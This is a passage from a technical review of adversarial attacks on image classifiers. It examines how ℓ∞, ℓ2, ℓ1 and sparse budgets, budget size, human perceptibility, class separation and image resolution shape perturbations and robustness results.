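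At these radii, the ℓ2 budget permits every perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget does, and the ℓ1 budget permits every perturbation that the ℓ2 budget does. The gain therefore could not have fallen from one row to the next, and a gain of 16 doesn't mean that ℓ1 attacks are twice as strong as ℓ∞ attacks. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) matches its budgets in the same way, multiplying the ℓ∞ budget by √d to get the ℓ2 budget. The second column is more informative for our purposes, because it shows that the best perturbation for the same model is flat under ℓ∞, graded under ℓ2 and a single spike under ℓ1.

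### Pixel limits and curved scores

In real images, pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. This limit matters most under ℓ1, where a common budget on CIFAR-10 is 12 but no single value can change by more than 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) therefore derives the best perturbation under both limits. The attacker changes the value with the largest weight as much as possible, then the value with the next largest weight, until the budget runs out. If no value in the example could change by more than 3, the ℓ1 solution would be (3, 1, 0, 0), with a gain of 14. If none could change by more than 1, it would be (1, 1, 1, 1), the same as the ℓ∞ solution.

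A random value between 0 and 1 can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction before it reaches the end of its range, so an L1 budget of 12 is enough to move about 24 values that far. Croce and Hein's exact formula gives slightly more, but still less than 1% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

A deep network is linear only locally. Near a given image, the gradient takes the place of w, but it changes as δ grows, so the formulas give the best direction for the next small step, not the finished pattern. Following the ℓ1 formula exactly would change only one value per step, which is far too slow. Croce and Hein's attack starts by changing a fifth of all values at once, then reduces that number until it roughly matches the one the formula gives.

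*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares the three norms on deep networks, using image-specific attacks on 500 photographs from a subset of ImageNet. As the linear model predicts, the perturbations were sparse under ℓ1, dense but uneven under ℓ2, with a few large changes and many small ones, and mostly similar in size across the image under ℓ∞. However, the sparsity also shifted when the researchers kept the norm and changed the loss or the search algorithm. They attribute this to the usual budgets being larger than many images require. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, for instance, ℓ1 changes of 7.3 or less fooled the model on half of 88 images, while the usual budget is 12. When the budget is larger than an image requires, many different perturbations succeed, and which one an attacker finds depends on the loss and the algorithm.

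### Universal patterns under ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Park and colleagues made targeted universal perturbations for a standard ResNet-18 on ImageNet-M10, under an ℓ2 budget of 6.0 and under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They cut random 80×80 patches out of each perturbation and measured how often each patch alone made the model classify images as the target class.

In the ℓ2 patterns, the patches with low success rates also had much smaller norms than the others. In the ℓ∞ patterns, patches with low success rates had about the same norm as the rest, whether Park and colleagues measured it in ℓ2 or in ℓ∞. In their pictures, an ℓ2 pattern has a few distinct shapes on a nearly empty background, while an ℓ∞ pattern has similar shapes with a busy texture covering the rest of the image.

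Suppose a linear model's weights in one corner of the image are a hundredth the size of those in the centre. Under ℓ2, the best perturbation changes the corner a hundredth as much as the centre, because the limit applies to the whole image and a larger change in the corner would leave less room for change elsewhere. Under ℓ∞, each pixel has its own limit, so the best perturbation changes the corner as much as the centre, even if the gain is tiny.

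The two budgets differ in size, which complicates the comparison a little. An ℓ∞ pattern that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 12, twice the ℓ2 budget. This larger budget may account for some of the extra texture. It is unlikely to explain the even spread on its own, because doubling an ℓ2 pattern would leave its empty regions just as empty relative to the rest.

The method of display also affects how a pattern looks. Before printing a pattern, Park and colleagues cut off values more than three standard deviations from zero and stretched the rest over the full brightness range. The pictures therefore show the relative strength of a pattern's parts, but not how visible the pattern would be on a photograph.

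The texture in the weak patches of an ℓ∞ pattern evidently contributes to the pattern's success. Park and colleagues tested this by setting the weak patches to zero, and separately by overwriting them with copies of the patch that had the highest success rate. Both changes lowered the success of the whole pattern. Park and colleagues describe the weak patches' contribution as a small boost and suggest that these patches interact with the rest of the pattern in a non-linear way.

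That may be right, but the linear model also predicts a drop in both cases. In a linear model, the best ℓ∞ pattern already has the best sign for every value, so erasing a region lowers the target score a little, and replacing it with a patch optimised for another region can only match or lower the score. A weak patch can also look useless on its own because an attack either succeeds or fails. A patch that adds 0.2 to the target score fails alone on an image that needs 3, but it can still make the attack succeed when the rest of the pattern has added 2.9.

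Universal patterns keep some of their effect when Park and colleagues shift them across the image, which is the stronger evidence for an interaction. If the network responds to a strong patch in many positions, extra copies of that patch should help more than faint texture does. They didn't, perhaps because a second bird's head adds little to the network's response once it has detected the first.

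We can't judge the importance of a region in an ℓ∞ pattern by how strong it looks. Bold texture may contribute very little to the attack, and texture with no recognisable content may still contribute something. Strength is a better guide in an ℓ2 pattern, because using more of the budget on one region leaves less for the others.

### Universal patterns made of a few strong dots

Some attacks limit the number of changed pixels instead of the size of the changes. Researchers call this count the ℓ0 norm, although it isn't strictly a norm. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, added such a limit to the singular-vector method. After each round of the power method, they keep the k largest entries of the pattern and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering k to its target.

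Sparse patterns trained on 256 images and changing only 5% of the pixels fooled ResNet-152 on 94.8% of ImageNet test images, the vision transformer ViT on 52.5% and EfficientNet-B3 on 15.2%. The ordinary dense version of the method, at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, fooled the same models on 35.9%, 26.0% and 13.5%. On ResNet-152, changing 0.27% of the pixels, about 135, was enough to match the dense pattern's fooling rate.

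The sparse attack is allowed to change a pixel value by the full range from 0 to 1, so these figures don't show that sparse patterns make better use of a budget. Changing 2,509 values by 1, one value in each of 5% of the pixels, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 50 before clipping to the valid range. A dense pattern at 10/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 15. The dots are also plainly visible, although people can still recognise the objects.

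The limit explains why the patterns consist of isolated strong dots, but not where the dots are. Kuvshinova and colleagues found that the dots were spread fairly evenly for most networks, while those for the EfficientNets looked more like random noise. For ViT, they formed a rough grid along the borders of the network's image patches. The grid reflects ViT's design, but the pattern also works on a network without patch borders. It fooled ResNet-101 on 98.3% of images, compared with 94.6% for ResNet-101's own pattern, and it fooled ViT itself on only 52.5%. Strong scattered dots seem to disturb ResNets in many arrangements, so even a feature that clearly comes from the model may not be why the attack succeeds.

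### Do ℓ1 attacks need a few large changes?

The recent research on ℓ1 budgets concerns image-specific perturbations, but it is relevant here because it tests whether spikes are necessary for fooling the model or are just the way to do so with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine networks and four datasets. For each p, the budget was chosen to cut the model's accuracy to a third of its usual level, so that all the attacks were about equally effective. Sparsity had a peak near p = 1.3, whereas the linear model predicts that perturbations become steadily sparser as p falls to 1. For adversarially trained models, this peak was the overall maximum.

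One study measured how many pixels ℓp attacks change at different values of p. It used Croce and Hein's attack, APGD-ℓ1, at p = 1 and a different algorithm for every larger p. On most models, the attack changed fewer pixels at p = 1.01 than at p = 1, although the budgets are almost the same. The researchers attribute this mainly to the change of algorithm. Adversarial training also had a large effect. Attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost the whole image to fool adversarially trained models, so an ℓ1 budget does not guarantee a sparse perturbation.

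A more direct test is to forbid large changes and see whether the attack still works. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value, which they lowered from 64/255 to 2/255. They enforced both limits at every step of the attack. They ran three ℓ1 attacks on six standard models, using only images that the model originally labelled correctly. The table shows their results for APGD-ℓ1, with the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.)

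| Model and dataset | ℓ1 budget | Success without a cap | Tightest cap | Success with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 96.0% | 16/255 | 92.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 96.9% | 8/255 | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 97.5% | 8/255 | 93.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 97.4% | 2/255 | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 | 89.0% | 4/255 | 85.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 20 | 63.5% | 4/255 | 67.3% |

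In all 18 combinations of attack and model, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough to keep 95% of the attack's success rate. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate, and the median reduction in the largest change was 80%.

The cap spread the changes over more values, and not just because the capped attacks used less of their budget. For each successful capped perturbation on ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues made an uncapped one with the same ℓ1 norm. The cap reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective number of changed values from 215 to 1,770. That is still only about 1.2% of the values in a 224×224 image, so the capped perturbations are much less concentrated but far from dense.

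Attacks succeed more often when they can adapt to the cap. When Shirian and colleagues ran APGD-ℓ1 on ResNet-18 without a cap and clipped the result to 16/255 afterwards, it succeeded on 46.7% of images, compared with 92.2% when they applied the cap during the search. For another attack, FMN-ℓ1, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. The large changes were essential to the perturbations found without a cap, but the model had other weaknesses that the attacks could exploit with smaller changes. Someone who saw only the clipped results would miss these weaknesses.

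In two rows of the table, the cap increases the success rate. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped searches must have missed some successful perturbations. On ViT-B/16, a looser cap of 32/255 raised success to 78.8%, so the 67.3% in the table is well below the best known result. The 97% figure is therefore relative to the uncapped attacks as the researchers ran them, not the strongest possible ones.

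Concentration seems to matter more for some robust models. On XCiT-S12, a transformer trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, none of the tested caps preserved 95% of APGD-ℓ1's success on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A third attack, SLIDE, kept 95% of its success with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, respectively. The effect of a cap therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, and success rates on these models were low even without a cap.

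Mixed limits date back to at least 2019, when *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* combined a maximum number of changed pixels with a limit on the change to each value. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, study how an attacker should distribute a shared budget under mixed limits. They allowed an average change of 4/255 per value and capped each location at around 12/255, so the attacker could use the full cap on about a third of the image. Without changing the set of permitted perturbations, they then added a term to the loss that rewards changes where the gradient on the clean image is large and penalises them elsewhere.

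On ten robust models, the guided attack raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three ordinary attacks under the same limits. The ordinary attacks put about 11% of their total change into the tenth of the image with the largest gradients, barely more than the 10% an even spread would put there. The guided attack put 19% to 30% there. Because the cap is three times the average change, a tenth of the image can normally hold at most about 30% of the total, which is also the optimal share under the linear model.

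More concentration did not always help. When Shirian and Vadaei increased the weight of the extra term on a CIFAR-10 model, success rose from 10.2% to 20.6% and then fell to 14.7%, while the perturbation kept getting more concentrated. In an ImageNet test, their map of where to use the budget raised success from 24.0% to 36.8%, but a randomly shuffled version of the map still raised it to 29.2%. The guided attack also remained weaker than an adapted version of APGD-ℓ1. So how much concentration helps depends on where the attacker concentrates the perturbation and how well the search works, and the same model and limits can yield quite different perturbations.

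### Checking a pattern under a second norm

Part of a pattern's appearance comes from the constraint, not the model. If an ℓ∞ pattern has even texture from edge to edge, or a sparse pattern consists of bright dots, the budget is the first explanation to consider. One can test this by recomputing the pattern for the same network under another norm, keeping the images, loss and algorithm the same where possible. Park and colleagues' patterns contain recognisable shapes for each target class under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the choice between these two norms can't explain the shapes. The texture around them changes with the norm, so it is much weaker evidence of what the network has learned.

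## How the size of the budget changes what an attack can show

A fooling rate at one budget is a single point on a curve. The full curve shows how quickly the fooling rate rises with the budget, and comparing the curves of several patterns or models can distinguish between explanations that would fit any single point equally well.

### Patterns of equal size

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted fooling rate against ℓ2 norm for CaffeNet on the ImageNet validation images. They took a universal perturbation made at an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 (on the 0–255 scale) and five other patterns, and rescaled each to a range of norms. The five were random noise, two perturbations that standard attacks had found for one randomly chosen image, the sum of the image-specific perturbations of all the training images, and the average ImageNet picture. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled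 the network on 85% of images, while random noise fooled it on 10%. The other four patterns also did far worse than the universal one at comparable norms.

A perturbation made for one image follows a direction to which the network is very sensitive, but that sensitivity seems mostly specific to that image. The average image tests whether any pattern with the typical colours of a photograph would be enough. The sum of single-image perturbations is the closest comparison, since it draws on the same training images as the universal perturbation. However, each term in the sum is computed from a clean image, and the procedure never checks whether the total still fools the network. The universal search computes each new change with the current pattern already added to the image. The comparison therefore isolates the direction of the pattern, specifically one that a search has adjusted to many images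 at once, but it doesn't show which features lie along that direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. That is ten times the budget for the universal perturbation and about 40% of the image's norm.

The curve for the universal perturbation is probably too low at sizes other than 2,000, because it comes from rescaling the one pattern found at 2,000. A new search at 1,000 might find a pattern that works better at that size than the old one scaled down by half.

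### Why one budget can mislead

A perfect attack's success rate never falls as the budget grows, because every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, but a real attack's success rate can fall. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with a form of adversarial training that reduces computation by finding each perturbation in a single gradient step. Sometimes a model trained this way resists the single-step attack, but its accuracy against attacks with several steps collapses to nearly zero.

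When Teymourian and colleagues varied the budget of the single-step attack on a model that had failed in this way, its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The model had learned to handle perturbations of roughly the size used in training, but not those between zero and that size. Someone who tested it only at 6/255 with this attack would have called it robust. Testing at a range of budgets, or with a stronger attack, reveals the problem. These perturbations were image-specific, but the same caution applies to rescaled universal ones, because doubling a pattern moves the image to a new point, where the network may respond quite differently.

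### Amplifying a universal pattern

Park and colleagues used a curve of this kind to study which features a universal perturbation exploits. They distinguish between robust and non-robust features, both of which are properties of the input that help predict the label. A perturbation within the budget can reverse a non-robust feature's link to the label, while a robust feature remains useful under any such perturbation.

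A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly. A universal pattern aimed at "bird" might therefore work by making every image a tiny bit more bird-like in a way that a robust model would also recognise. If so, Park and colleagues reasoned, a robust model should eventually react when the pattern gets strong enough. They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-M10:

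1. They made a universal perturbation δ for the target "bird" on a standard model, at an ℓ2 budget of 6.0.
2. They multiplied it by a factor t and measured the targeted success rate of t·δ on three models: the original, a second standard model trained independently, and a robust model trained at an ℓ2 budget of 6.0.
3. They made another universal perturbation on the robust model, at an ℓ2 budget of 30, and tested rescaled versions of it too.

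The attack's success rate rose with t on both standard models, but the attack had no effect on the robust model at any tested scale. By contrast, the pattern made on the robust model affected both kinds of model, and it still fooled the standard model when scaled down.

This last result shows that the robust model is not immune to universal patterns, and that the standard model also responds to whatever the robust model uses. Transfer fails only from the standard model to the robust one. Park and colleagues infer that universal perturbations of standard models work mainly through non-robust features. The second standard model also makes it less likely that the pattern exploits a quirk of one training run.

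The test's weak point is that it multiplies the whole pattern by five. Park and colleagues wanted to amplify the robust and non-robust content separately, but nobody had a tool for that, so they used what they call "a simpler proxy". If a pattern contains a faint robust feature along with a lot of texture that only standard models respond to, the amplified texture might hide the robust feature from the robust model. A robust model is also an imperfect detector of robust features. This one is less accurate on clean images than the standard model, so it has presumably missed some useful features, some of which could be robust. The test makes a large contribution from robust features unlikely but can't rule it out.

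Park and colleagues also amplified small patches of the pattern. At every scale, the patches that looked most like part of a bird had the most effect on the standard model, and none of them triggered the robust one. They suggest that non-robust features are sometimes things people can recognise, such as a faint bird's head. That reading seems reasonable but slightly odd, because the robust model is good at recognising real birds yet doesn't respond to a shape that people find bird-like, even when it is strongly amplified. Either the shape lacks something the robust model relies on, such as the right colours or the rest of the bird, or what people see in the magnified pattern is a poor guide to what the standard model detects in it.

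### Why robust models need larger budgets

The robust model's pattern had an ℓ2 budget five times as large as the standard model's. The linear model from the previous section gives a reason. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can raise a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁, so if the target class is behind by m, the attacker needs a budget of at least m/‖w‖₁. Adversarial training penalises large responses to small changes. If it halves ‖w‖₁ and leaves m unchanged, the necessary budget doubles.

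In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019) searched for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which a universal perturbation makes the model mislabel 75% of images, rather than fixing the budget and reporting the success rate. They also changed adversarial training so that a group of images (up to 64 on CIFAR-10) shares one perturbation, instead of each image getting its own. This makes the training attack more like a universal one.

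| Dataset and model | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest universal budget (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | standard | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| | shared, no loss of accuracy | about 93% | 22.7 |
| | shared, some loss | about 90% | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, WideResNet-50 | standard | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| | shared, no loss of accuracy | about 78% | 15.0 |
| | shared, some loss | 72.7% | 25.6 |

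Ordinary adversarial training also worked well. On CIFAR-10, its budgets were only about 5 lower than those for groups of 64 at the same clean accuracy. All these figures are upper bounds, because a better search might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

At 25.6 out of 255, the universal patterns are clearly visible on a photograph. That is partly a matter of size, but Mummadi and colleagues also found that universal and image-specific perturbations differ in content. They attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene, trying to make the networks output the labels of one particular other scene. An image-specific perturbation added structure from the target scene, such as vegetation, and weakened structure in the original, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't weaken the windowsill's edges, because the same pattern is applied to every image, wherever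 the windowsill is. It has to add evidence for the target strong enough to outweigh whatever the image already contains. When training has removed the model's responses to faint cues, the attacker has to use bold patterns that resemble the target.

The street-scene results fit this explanation. The budget a universal attack needed to produce the target labels rose from 19.9 out of 255 for a standard model to 62.5 with ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 with shared training. But image-specific attacks needed a smaller budget against shared training (5.9) than against ordinary adversarial training (11). Shared training seems to protect mainly against added structure, which is all a universal attack can use. The test set had only 16 images, so these numbers are rough.

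The robust models' patterns are both larger and more recognisable, so we can't tell from these experiments alone how much of the resemblance comes from the model and how much from the budget. To find out, we would have to run a new search on the standard model at the larger budget and compare the two patterns. The scaling test by Park and colleagues helps somewhat. An amplified standard pattern still doesn't affect the robust model, so the two patterns must differ in more than strength.

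### Fixing the effect instead of the budget

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) ran into the same problem with models of the human visual system. The study fitted linear formulas that predict brain activity from the internal values of image networks. The activity came from scans of four people looking at photographs, and was measured in three brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies and places respectively. Fourteen standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 predicted this activity about equally well.

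McNeal and Ratan Murty then perturbed each image to change the predicted activity as much as possible. Perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 5 drastically changed the predictions of standard models, although people in a small pilot test could not notice them. The predicted response of the face region to a face could drop from strong to extremely weak, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. Standard models were already highly sensitive at a budget of 1. The robust models' predictions changed much less, and the sensitivity curves distinguished the models far better than their accuracy at predicting brain activity did.

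At this fixed budget, looking at the perturbations didn't reveal much. Those for standard models looked like noise, and those for robust models were too weak to have much effect. So McNeal and Ratan Murty fixed the size of the effect and let the budget vary. Standard models then reached the target with changes too small to see, while robust models needed substantially larger perturbations that made visual sense. Perturbations aimed at the face region made pictures look more or less like faces, and some of those aimed at the place region turned people into background. The robust models' perturbations also changed the predictions of other models, especially other robust ones, more than noise of the same size did.

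This is good evidence that robust models respond to something closer to what people perceive. It is weaker evidence that standard models don't, because an attack that stops as soon as it reaches its target will never produce a face if a few faint changes are enough. The fixed-effect test gives the robust models a larger budget, which leaves more room for a face to appear. McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't scan anyone looking at the perturbed pictures, so the predicted changes in brain activity are still untested. All the perturbations were image-specific, and universal ones might not behave the same way.

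### When people can see the perturbation

Recent measurements don't support a general rule that perturbations of 8/255 are imperceptible, though researchers often describe them that way. *RAID* does not call its own perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255. Besides LPIPS, it reports their average SSIM, which was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. SSIM measures how well an altered image preserves local structure, and identical images score 1.

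Tests of whether people notice perturbations give mixed results. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), participants compared original and perturbed photographs of faces, and were wrong 65% of the time at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also found that people rarely detect small perturbations, but suggests that those at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), however, people who sorted 50 pictures into perturbed and clean ones spotted only 42% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. The six election experts mentioned earlier also judged 16/255 imperceptible on their images. Having the original to compare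 with probably makes a large difference, and so does the kind of picture, since noise is easier to see on smooth skin than on gravel.

How visible a perturbation is at a given budget also depends on the attack. The 2026 study showed people 40 pictures, each perturbed at 16/255 by one of four attacks, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks on street photographs at 8/255 and finds that one causes 7.7 times as much visual difference as the other, as measured by LPIPS. The attack that caused more visual difference changed 99.3% of the pixels, while the other changed 61.3%. Such a gap is to be expected under the ℓ∞ norm, which doesn't measure how many pixels change.

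The visibility of the noise matters for security, since a person who notices it may stop trusting the picture. It matters less for studying what a model has learned. If a dog is still recognizable in a visibly noisy photograph, a model that calls it a truck has made a mistake. The budget is too large for this purpose only when the correct answer becomes doubtful.

### When the correct label changes

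In their CIFAR-10 study, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images attacked at 8/255 to be invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. In most of the invalid images, the original object had become too unclear to recognise. But 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. If an attack made a cat look like a dog, for example, the model was marked wrong for giving the same answer as most of the people.

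Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, which is close to the limit they predict for ever larger models and datasets. However, the human estimate assumes that people would be right on all 7,371 images that the model got right.

More recent evidence supports this. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) concerns a defence that classifies an image at several resolutions at once. An earlier evaluation had found almost no robustness, but it used perturbations substantially larger than the stated budget. The note reports that, with the 8/255 limit properly enforced, the defence has a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attack, and that some of the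 successful perturbations appear to change the class that people see.

At larger budgets, changes that make people see a different digit can be found without a model. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit, searched the training set for the image of a different digit that most resembled it after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards that image as far as the ℓ∞ budget allowed. They counted a success when at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

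| ℓ∞ budget (0–1 scale) | Automatic changes | Hand-made changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST test images under any perturbation up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as right even when the perturbed image shows another digit. A model can therefore keep improving its score on a robustness test by ignoring changes that alter what the image shows.

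For natural images, the evidence is more scattered. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain (also an ImageNet class), changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 could move an image from one CIFAR-10 class towards another. Random noise of the same size does not have these effects, so whether a perturbation changes what people see depends on its pattern as well as its size.

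### How far apart the classes are

One way to choose a limit without asking people is to measure how close images of different classes come to each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances for four datasets under the ℓ∞ norm in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. The last column gives half of the smallest distance on the 0–255 scale.

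| Dataset | Usual budget, by Yang and colleagues' count | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 23/255 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first removed a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

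Half the distance between classes matters because a classifier can, in principle, be perfectly accurate and still resist every smaller perturbation. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. The argument fails for perturbations larger than r, because images from two classes can be perturbed into the same image. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses each dataset's r as the budget for tests with random noise.

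Perturbations smaller than r can still change an image's correct label. For MNIST, r is about 0.37, but Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people read in about a fifth to a quarter of cases at 0.3. For CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255, more than three times the budget at which Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images. Because r is based only on distances between images in the dataset, it doesn't account for a perturbed 3 that now looks like a 5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that a larger sample could contain closer pairs.

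The ℓ∞ norm also makes the classes look better separated than they are. Two photographs are at least 0.2 apart if any pixel value differs by 0.2, as in nearly any two photographs, including two of the same dog. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be closer to one from another class than to any from its own, even when the classes are well separated. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists for the given images, but not that its answers on perturbed images would match what people see.

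Class distance is more useful as a warning. A budget above r is suspect even by this generous standard, and some of the universal patterns for robust models exceed r. The CIFAR-10 pattern that Mummadi and colleagues needed for their most robust model has a size of 44/255, while r is 27/255. Park and colleagues' ℓ2 budget of 30 for their robust model is well above the 19 that Tramèr and colleagues needed to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. A universal perturbation doesn't depend on the image, so it can't erase the goldfinch, and the original object probably often remains recognisable. But if the pattern also adds a visible bird's head to every photograph, "bird" is no longer clearly a wrong answer, and the success rate partly measures how well the model recognises what the attacker has drawn.

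## How image size changes the meaning of a budget

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the same maximum change to each value in a CIFAR-10 image and a 224×224 ImageNet image, but a much larger total change to the ImageNet image, which has 49 times as many values. A fixed ℓ2 budget limits the total change equally in both images, so a change spread across all the values must be smaller per value in the ImageNet image. To compare attacks on images of different sizes, we have to decide whether to hold the per-value limit or the total limit fixed, and the choice can reverse the result.

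### Converting a budget from one size to another

No entry of δ is larger than ‖δ‖∞, so each squared entry is at most ‖δ‖∞², and all d of them add up to at most d·‖δ‖∞². Taking the square root gives

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The two sides are equal when every value changes by the same amount. Since √d is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

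Dividing an ℓ2 norm by √d gives the root mean square (RMS) change, a measure of the typical change per value. The table lists the RMS change for the ℓ2 budgets from earlier sections.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | RMS change per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.6/255 |
| ImageNet-M10 | 6.0 | 3.9/255 |
| ImageNet | 7.8 | 5.2/255 |
| ImageNet-M10, attack on a robust model | 30 | 19.7/255 |

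Park and colleagues use budgets of 1.0 on small images and 6.0 on large ones, which are similar per value (an exact match for 1.0 would be 7.0). If their patterns look different at the two sizes, the slightly smaller budget per value on the large images is unlikely to be the main reason.

ℓ1 budgets depend even more on image size, because the ℓ1 norm of an even change grows with d instead of √d. The experiments with capped ℓ1 attacks used budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Per value, these come to an average of 0.33/255 and 0.034/255, so the larger number was about ten times as strict.

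Suppose we enlarge a 32×32 image and its perturbation to 64×64 by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block. Both look the same as before, and the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm and RMS haven't changed, but its ℓ2 norm has doubled and its ℓ1 norm has quadrupled. RMS is therefore the fairer measure across sizes for a change spread over the whole image. It is less fair for an attack that needs a fixed number of pixels, such as a small patch of texture, because the patch's RMS shrinks as the image around it grows, even though its ℓ2 norm stays the same.

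### More inputs, more small effects to add up

To first order, the best ℓ∞ perturbation raises the loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, as in the linear model from the section on norms. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues worked out how this norm depends on image size.

Their starting point is a single neuron connected to all d input values. Before training, a neuron gets random weights, and the usual recipe makes the weights smaller when there are more inputs, with a typical size of 1/√d. This keeps the neuron's ordinary output at about the same size however many inputs it has. It does not do the same for an attack:

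| Inputs | Typical weight | ℓ1 norm of the weights | ℓ2 norm of the weights | Effect of the best ℓ∞ change of 0.01 | Typical effect of random changes of ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The attacker chooses the sign of every change so that all the small effects add up, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel. With 100 times as many inputs, the attack has ten times the effect and the noise has the same effect. An earlier analysis of linear models had predicted that the attack's effect would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d because the weights shrink as d grows. They proved that the same √d growth holds at initialisation for fully connected and convolutional networks of almost any design.

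The ℓ2 norm of the gradient does not grow with image size, so a fixed ℓ2 budget has the same first-order effect on a small image as on a large one. The paper also concludes, correctly, that untrained networks become more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks as images grow, but this result assumes an ℓ2 budget that grows with √d to keep the change per value constant.

Training changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't cover trained networks. To test them, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew with √d, and so did vulnerability at a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

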